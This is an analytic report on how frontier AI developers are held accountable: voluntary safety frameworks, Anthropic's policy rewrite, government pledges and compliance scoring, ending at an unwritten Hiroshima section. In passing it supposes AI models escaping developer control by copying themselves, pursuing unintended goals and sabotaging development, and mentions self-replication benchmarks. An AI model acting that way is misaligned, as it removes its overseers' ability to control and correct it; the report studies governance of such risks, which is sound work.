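# Public, private and hybrid instruments for frontier AI safety

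## What are public, private and hybrid instruments, and when is one enforceable?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three main concerns about severe harm are that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks or assist people who do, or escape its developer's control, for instance by copying itself onto outside computers. Experts dispute how close these dangers are, but testers can measure some of the underlying abilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six AI governance regimes, cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Models completed cybersecurity tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience and achieved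 success rates above 60% on benchmark tasks in self-replication. Rost adds that replication in the real world remains unlikely under current conditions.

Companies, governments and standards bodies have produced a large and untidy collection of instruments that aim to shape how developers manage the risks of frontier AI: pledges, company policies, codes, technical standards, contracts and laws. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to sort AI policy instruments by level of abstraction, in which the number of layers grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Some instruments bind a developer and others only record its intentions. A document's title is a poor guide to which kind it is, because a "code" can carry legal consequences and a "law" may leave nobody able to check compliance.

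### Voluntary and private

An instrument is voluntary if a developer can decline it without breaking a legal duty, and mandatory otherwise. It is private if a company or an industry body writes and applies it, and public if a state or an international body does. Governments issue a good deal of voluntary guidance, although people often assume that all public instruments are mandatory and all voluntary ones private. For example, no manufacturer has to seek the Blue Angel eco-label, which Germany launched in 1978, and no AI company has to adopt the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

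Private rules can be hard to refuse. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, studied codes of conduct on labour, human rights and the environment. They use "voluntary" only in the sense that no law requires a firm to adhere. Pressure from campaigners, customers and trade associations makes some of these codes compulsory in practice. A supplier that wants to sell to a large retailer has little choice about the retailer's code, and once the supplier signs a contract that includes it, a court can enforce it. An AI developer would be in the same position if its biggest customer wrote a testing requirement into their contract.

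### Four tasks

Several bodies usually govern a developer. Abbott and Snidal split regulation into making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, deciding on compliance, and imposing sanctions. Promotion and implementation matter less for holding a company to account, which leaves four tasks: writing the rule, monitoring the company, deciding whether it has broken the rule, and penalizing a breach. An instrument is hybrid when state and private bodies divide these tasks between them.

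US securities regulation is a clear example of a hybrid instrument. Under a 1934 statute, the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote rules, and a private trade body, the National Association of Securities Dealers, inspected its own members' books for breaches. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, reports that the association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while SEC inspectors reached 5.5% of the dealers outside it in 1969. The EU divides the tasks differently for AI. Industry helps write the code of practice for general-purpose models, and public authorities enforce the AI Act that underlies it. A developer that writes its own policy and pays an outside laboratory to check it has a better check than it would alone, but the instrument is still private because both bodies are private.

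Abbott and Snidal place regulatory schemes on a "governance triangle", with states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at the corners. The larger an actor's share in running a scheme, the closer the scheme lies to that actor's corner. The triangle has seven zones: three for schemes that one kind of actor dominates, three for schemes that two kinds share, and one in the middle for schemes that all three share. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme after the Bhopal disaster, lies in the firms' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, which firms and NGOs run jointly, lies between those two corners, and the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds lies in the middle. "NGO" here covers every private actor except the firms that the scheme regulates, including trade unions, student groups and socially responsible investors. An independent laboratory that tests AI models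 would therefore count as an NGO.

On Abbott and Snidal's triangle, a statute belongs in the states' corner and a developer's safety framework in the firms' corner. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When Abbott and Snidal drew the triangle, there were many schemes in those two corners and few in the zones that states shared with other actors. The triangle is a limited guide to enforcement because it shows who takes part in a scheme, not how binding the result is. India's Employment of Children Act of 1938, a binding law, is in the same corner as the Blue Angel, a voluntary environmental label. The triangle also represents each scheme as a single point, although Abbott and Snidal acknowledge that different actors may lead at different stages. Splitting a scheme into its four tasks recovers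 that detail.

### Why firms regulate themselves

A standard for the shape of a plug more or less enforces itself, because every manufacturer wants its plugs to fit. With safety rules, a company can save time or money by doing less, whatever its rivals do. Abbott and Snidal treat this situation, known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma, as the normal setting for regulation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar problem among AI developers, where the company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

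Companies still write rules for themselves, partly because of customers and reputation and partly because they expect legislation if they do not. The second motive is the "shadow of the state", a phrase from the subtitle of *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009). Suppose a hypothetical company expects a new law to cost it $100 million and puts the chance of that law at 40%. If publishing a code would lower the chance to 15%, the code is worth up to $25 million to the company. If legislators lose interest and the chance drops to 5% even without the code, the code is worth at most $5 million, and a company with no other motive will let it lapse.

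Such a code only has to satisfy legislators, whether or not it works. Abbott and Snidal note that some firms have tried to avert regulation with largely symbolic codes, a few of which turned out to be shams. Mengesha uses the term "cheap talk" for commitments that a company can announce without giving anything up and is unlikely to honour.

Enforced self-regulation, which the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982, sets out the state's role in writing. He began by observing that companies are often better inspectors than governments. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, on a visit the staff knew about in advance. But being better able to police itself does not necessarily make a company more willing to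 do so.

Under Braithwaite's scheme, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax. Outside groups may comment, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set in legislation. The company sets up an independent compliance group to do most of the inspecting, and government inspectors mainly audit that group. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaches of the approved rules are punishable by law.

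Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, later placed this arrangement partway up an "enforcement pyramid", between pure self-regulation and direct government command. A regulator moves up the pyramid when an industry performs badly and down when it improves. They argue that the tougher the measures at the top, the less often the regulator will have to use them. They accept that cooperation between agencies and industry can lead to capture and corruption, and propose giving citizens' associations a role to guard against this. Frontier AI adds another difficulty, because an agency can send back lax rules only if it can recognise them. Rost argues more generally that oversight requires an overseer who can independently evaluate what it oversees.

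### The accountability test

A company can have rules, and even a regulator, without being accountable in any strict sense. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain to the forum what it has done and why. The forum can question that account and judge the conduct, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. This definition yields five questions for judging whether an AI developer is accountable.

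1. *Who owes the duty?* Bovens requires an identifiable actor under an obligation, formal or informal. The duty may fall on a parent company, a subsidiary or a named officer; "the industry" is too vague to owe one.
2. *Can it be checked?* Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards. A company's pledge may contain no such standard, so its precision needs a question to itself.
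3. *Does evidence leave the company?* A forum cannot question conduct that it knows nothing about.
4. *Who may judge?* Someone must be entitled to ask for reasons and reach a verdict.
5. *What consequence can follow?* The forum need not impose it. Ombudsmen and many audit offices expose failures and leave it to parliament to act on them.

Publication alone is not enough for accountability. Bovens counts transparency as a precondition, but a document on a website obliges nobody in particular to scrutinise it. Scholars disagree about whether the fifth question, about sanctions, belongs in the definition at all. Some require only that an actor report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens also requires that sanctions be possible, though not that they be used, because otherwise the actor is merely offering information. The stricter view seems more useful for AI, since developers already publish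 a good deal.

Consequences can be legal or reputational. A body with authority imposes legal consequences, such as fines, orders or awards of damages, and can do so even when the public has no complaint against the company. Reputational consequences, such as bad press or the loss of customers and staff, require no statute and may come sooner, but they depend on an audience that learns of the breach, cares about it and can take its business or labour elsewhere. Abbott and Snidal judge pressure from such audiences to be weaker and more uncertain than state action.

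Private pressure can have legal force. Miles Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (2025) lists procurement requirements, insurers' criteria and investors' due diligence among the ways to make developers follow safety standards. A buyer, for example, can sue a developer that breaches a procurement contract. An instrument is fully enforceable when someone outside the developer can establish a breach and impose or obtain a legal consequence for it.

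### One pledge in five versions

A company might announce on its blog that it will test its next model for biological-weapon risk before release. The post makes clear who owes the duty, at least morally, but little else. It doesn't define the test, so an afternoon of questioning the model would count. Nobody outside the company would see the result, and if the company broke its promise, it would face only embarrassment unless some general law on misleading statements applied.

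In the second version, the company specifies the test in advance. Two groups of volunteers without laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in task, one with the model and one with only the internet. The company will hold the release if the first group's success rate is more than ten percentage points higher. If 31% succeed with the model and 18% without it, the gap is 13 points and the company should hold the release. This commitment can be checked against the test results, but only the company knows the figures.

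An outside laboratory then takes over the test and publishes the result, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Readers outside the company can now see the 13-point gap and the release the following week. They can protest, but they cannot require the company to explain.

In the fourth version, a statute turns the promise into a legal duty and empowers a regulator to receive the report, question the company and decide whether it broke its rule. The regulator is the forum that may judge. The instrument is now hybrid because the company wrote the test, a laboratory checks and the state judges.

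The last element is a fine, which adds a legal consequence. Even a guaranteed fine of $20 million would not deter a company that cared only about money and stood to lose $50 million from a delay. According to work by Viscusi and Zeckhauser that Braithwaite draws on, the cost of compliance rises steeply as a standard becomes stricter, while the expected penalty stays roughly constant, so more firms choose to risk the penalty. Past some point, a stricter test with the same fine could make the industry less safe overall. A fine also comes after the release. A regulator with a veto, which Bovens counts among the possible consequences, could stop the release.

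The later elements depend on the earlier ones. If a regulator could fine the company but the only rule were the original blog post, the company could comply by asking its model a few questions.

### Attempts to score existing instruments

In 2026 an analyst writing on an online forum tried to measure how well existing instruments cover the risks of AI. The analyst scored 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's safety framework, against 29 kinds of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it contained some measures against it, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Only 2% of the scores were 3s, almost all of them for the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Yet on alignment and control, the category closest to frontier safety, Anthropic's framework averaged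 2.3 and the AI Act 1.3.

The average of 0.64 is weak evidence about frontier safety. The 29 risks include job losses and the decline of human skills, which a policy on dangerous capabilities is not meant to address. The scale also combines coverage and enforcement, so a score of 3 requires both. The reported figures conflict. The analyst states that no company policy scored a 3 on any risk, but Anthropic's framework could not average 2.3 without at least one. One person assigned every score from the texts, with no second scorer to check the judgements. The analyst did publish the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores, so others can dispute them, and conceded that the scale does not distinguish a well-drafted provision from a poor one.

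Rost instead asked whether Bovens's three conditions for accountability (information, debate and judgement) operate in practice, and rated frontier developers' voluntary commitments "failing", the EU AI Act "strained" and US regulation of AI medical devices "strong". Company policies therefore did best in the comparison of content but worst on accountability. Both can be true because a company can write a thorough policy that nobody else has the authority to enforce.

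Rost's ratings are also one analyst's judgements, as the paper acknowledges, and the argument for the lowest rating is overstated. It relies on the claim that developers only report on themselves, with no external verification, but the same paper records that some developers gave the UK institute access to particular models before release. Some evidence therefore did reach an outside body, although the companies could withdraw that access at any time, which is enough to justify a low rating.

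## What have developers promised on their own?

By December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Several wrote theirs after promising governments in Seoul in 2024 that they would. METR found much the same elements in most of them: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief could copy to run the model), safeguards for released models, conditions for halting deployment or development, and arrangements for testing, oversight and revision.

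The core of a framework is an if-then commitment: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. This lets the company put off costly precautions until a model needs them, and lets outsiders know in advance what the company has promised.

### How a framework works

A company first decides which risks to cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It has no separate threshold for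 cyberattacks.

Developers set a threshold for each risk. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons covers systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold for the same risk also concerns help to people with only basic training, and its "Critical" threshold is higher. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first level for AI research once its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Words such as "significantly" and "substantially" leave developers considerable room to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

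Anthropic has tried to be more exact about automated research. It considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

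The company then tests the model. Anthropic's early policy specified some tests in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is still far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests go out of date and may miss new dangers. Outsiders can therefore no longer compare a result with a pass mark. Test results can also understate what a model can do. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

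Developers promise safeguards for models that cross a capability threshold. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters for dangerous content at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", rewards for people who report ways around them, and controls against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High level, and also during development at its Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It therefore acted without waiting for proof of the danger. It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the framework barely specifies a level of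 assurance, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

Executives decide whether the evidence is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

The company can also change the rules. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if its content had "persuasive effectiveness strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on certain beliefs. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because, in its view, persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found that argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In the same revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released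 a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic went further the following year. Since September 2023 its policy had contained what the company described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or store a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, the company first had to put the stricter safeguards in place and confirm that the model did not need more. Mengesha notes, however, that Anthropic could lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

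Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked in the old policy and make its decisions more transparent. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

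Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own, and Anthropic will delay until it matches their standard. If a competitor only introduces one better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but need not delay.

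The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the change as a decision not to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The policy's text is looser, because neither duty to delay would apply if a careless rival were level with Anthropic but had released nothing. The policy also does not define a significant lead, so a company that believed it was three months ahead would have to decide whether that counted. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to do so.

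Two new kinds of document accompany the weaker pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. In February, for example, Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that would find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic made that assessment itself, though the goal is easier to check than many of the promises in the policy itself.

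### The argument over the pause

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, so a unilateral pause could leave the world less safe. If one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

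The argument has some force, since one company's restraint does not stop its competitors. But it assumes that the company's presence at the frontier does more good than harm, which any developer can believe about itself. If every developer has such a clause and may relax its safeguards once a rival has done so, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. Mengesha makes a similar criticism of the allowance in the earlier policy, which responded to competitors' actions, as a good coordination mechanism should, but only by relaxing commitments.

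Critics also objected to how Anthropic treated its earlier promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that withdrawing them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintains that the mistake was making such specific commitments and that aspirational goals work better. In a second post, thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action and advises readers not to treat it as a set of commitments. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic fails to follow its own recommendations for the industry while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

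The complaint about reliance stands even if Karnofsky is right that the old rules were badly designed. Such a promise is meant to hold when keeping it becomes hard. Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused. The policy's amendment rule allowed the withdrawal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it, and Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

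Smaller amendments support the same conclusion. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed tests, which is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. Still, Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one. A framework can bind a company in a limited sense, because the company must either comply or change the text publicly and risk criticism. That risk may be enough to make some companies comply.

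### The threshold Anthropic met in November

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told prospective investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the rewritten policy's automated-research threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

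In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying, based on later evidence, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

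On 8 July, a week before METR's reference date, Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold. It specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress constant or slowing. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved hard to define. This explanation is reasonable, and the change may not have altered the result. But it is hard for outsiders to hold a developer to a rule that it redefines shortly before applying it.

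Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' goals, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for signs of sabotage. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and finished the work on its filters in October, so some of what the threshold called for was not new. The stricter duties apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic had judged the day before the filing that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, was not one. The duty to delay can also cover a model that Anthropic will soon develop, but only if Anthropic judges that its rivals are well behind or that they all have strong safeguards. When Anthropic paused general releases at the end of November and put off its next training run, its chief executive called the delay in training a proactive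 step, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Checks inside the company

Directors, trustees and staff can slow or question these decisions. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. The Trust receives regular briefings and the Risk Reports. Since April 2026 it has also been able to approve the choice of external reviewers and request a review. The Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger from other companies' systems. This is the strongest internal check in the policy, because it applies when competition is most likely to distort the decision. The board must consult the Trust about changes to the policy itself, but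 does not need its approval.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It reviews its own compliance regularly and commissions an outside review about once a year, but the outside review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were sound. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

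The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's framework, and Google DeepMind assigns approval of its response plans to corporate governance bodies. Braithwaite's scheme required a compliance director to tell the regulator when managers overruled the director, but a voluntary policy would not impose that duty on a Responsible Scaling Officer whom the chief executive overruled.

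Frameworks do best on the first question of the accountability test, because a named company makes the promise. Outsiders can check whether a Risk Report appears on time but not whether an argument for safety is "strong", since they have no agreed standard. Some evidence reaches them through redacted reports, reviewers and embedded evaluators. Executives and directors judge compliance, and outsiders can only comment. Unless a law or contract gives a framework legal force, breaching it damages only the company's reputation.

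### Comparing notes and comparing companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one company discovers a method that defeats its filters, for instance, it can warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. The arrangement does little for public accountability, though, because the information goes from one developer to another.

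The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to create public pressure through its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on eight companies from public documents and a company survey. The evidence covered 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded each company from A to F.

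| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which concerns plans to control systems far more capable than today's. The ranking is probably more informative than the exact grades, which depend on the choice of indicators and on experts' opinions of them. A company can also score higher by publishing more, even if its practice is no safer. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they don't reflect it.

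### Emergencies that no single company can handle

A framework governs one company's models, and its safeguards are mostly meant to prevent harm. Mengesha describes a "coordination gap" in which developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and governments have no shared plan for an emergency that prevention has failed to stop. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear triggers, but the triggers are internal and deal with each type of hazard separately. One emergency Mengesha describes is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Another is a cyberattack that spreads until it disables the safety procedures of biological laboratories. In such a crisis, the people who needed to act together might be discussing the problem for the first time.

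Other fields have prepared for emergencies. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. AI emergencies may be harder to classify, as the escaped model shows. Mengesha also draws on experiments in which players contribute money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When players do not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed. AI companies also disagree about where the danger lies, though they are few and know one another, so they may behave differently from players in a game.

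Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. If a developer planned to ask its cloud provider to shut down an escaped model, but the provider planned to act only on a government order, the registry would reveal the conflict before an emergency. Good plans could earn a company access to public computing resources or government contracts, and a company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

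Mengesha's diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Mengesha suggests that transparency without legal commitments might be enough to improve coordination substantially, and the cloud example shows how it could. Making a company forfeit a bond is harder, because someone must have the authority to decide that the company's trigger was met, and the company will have a strong incentive to dispute that decision. The proposal also describes existing frameworks as containing firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment, but Anthropic's no longer does. A registry could still help with Anthropic's conditional promises, which depend on what its competitors are building and how well they protect it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

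## What have developers promised governments, and have they kept the promises?

Since 2023, governments have persuaded groups of developers to make the same promises at the same time. The main examples, all voluntary, are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Their advantage over a company's own safety framework is that no developer can rewrite the text alone.

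### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments:

- to have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous capabilities, a practice known as red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
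- to protect the weights of unreleased models;
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- to report publicly on what their models can do and how they tested them;
- to study risks to society;
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The July version covered only models that were more powerful overall than every model then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could therefore have released one model after another without the commitments applying. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, which closed this loophole.

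Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their White House commitments. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted at the time that companies would face no punishment for breaking them. The Biden administration said it would remind companies of their responsibilities and was already drafting an executive order on AI, according to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded the executive order but did not formally end the commitments. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some, including Inflection, explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

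### Scoring the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies had kept these commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

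OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none earned full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies could earn at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 available (20.8%). The highest average, 92.2%, was for identifying AI-generated sound and images, but many companies received those points because they made no audio or image models. Four of the 30 indicators concern this commitment, so a company could score 13.3%, the same as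 Apple's total, for promises that did not apply to it.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate document. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with a good programme for detecting insider threats may have sensible reasons not to describe it. The scores can also overstate a company's performance, because the researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also undermined it. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

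It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Sharing information with the government offers less commercial benefit, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show success and require each company to report its progress, perhaps after six months.

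### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies made them at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, and four more joined later. The signatories included xAI and developers from China, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

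Each company chose its own thresholds and could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The two host governments set up no inspectorate and no penalties, but outsiders could still check whether companies met the deadline. METR had counted only twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, so by its count at least eight of the twenty signatories still had not published one ten months after the deadline.

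Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy, which makes no exception for what competitors do. The signatories allowed themselves to change their approach as the science developed if they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic explained its changes. No one has the authority to decide whether that provision covers weakening the central promise.

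Two other disputes concern lateness. xAI published a framework on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, but labelled it a draft. The draft covered only models that were not yet in development, and xAI did not explain in it how the company would choose its safeguards. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline without a public explanation, and in July released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report. It published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late, together with a report on Grok 4. The nearest thing to a reply came in July, when Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Even if it had, xAI had promised to publish a framework by February, and a draft that applied to none of its existing models did not fulfil that promise.

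It is less clear whether Google kept its promises. In March 2025 the company gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling the release experimental, and published a brief first safety report 22 days later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had already said that it publishes such reports once a model is generally available, and that it had tested this model before releasing it. In reply to the letter, it said that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

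Google can fairly argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments, which include public reporting on models but set no date for it. Its position is weaker under the 2023 White House commitments, in which it promised a report for every significant public release within their scope. People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks, and the "experimental" label did not limit what they could do with it.

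### The Hiroshima code

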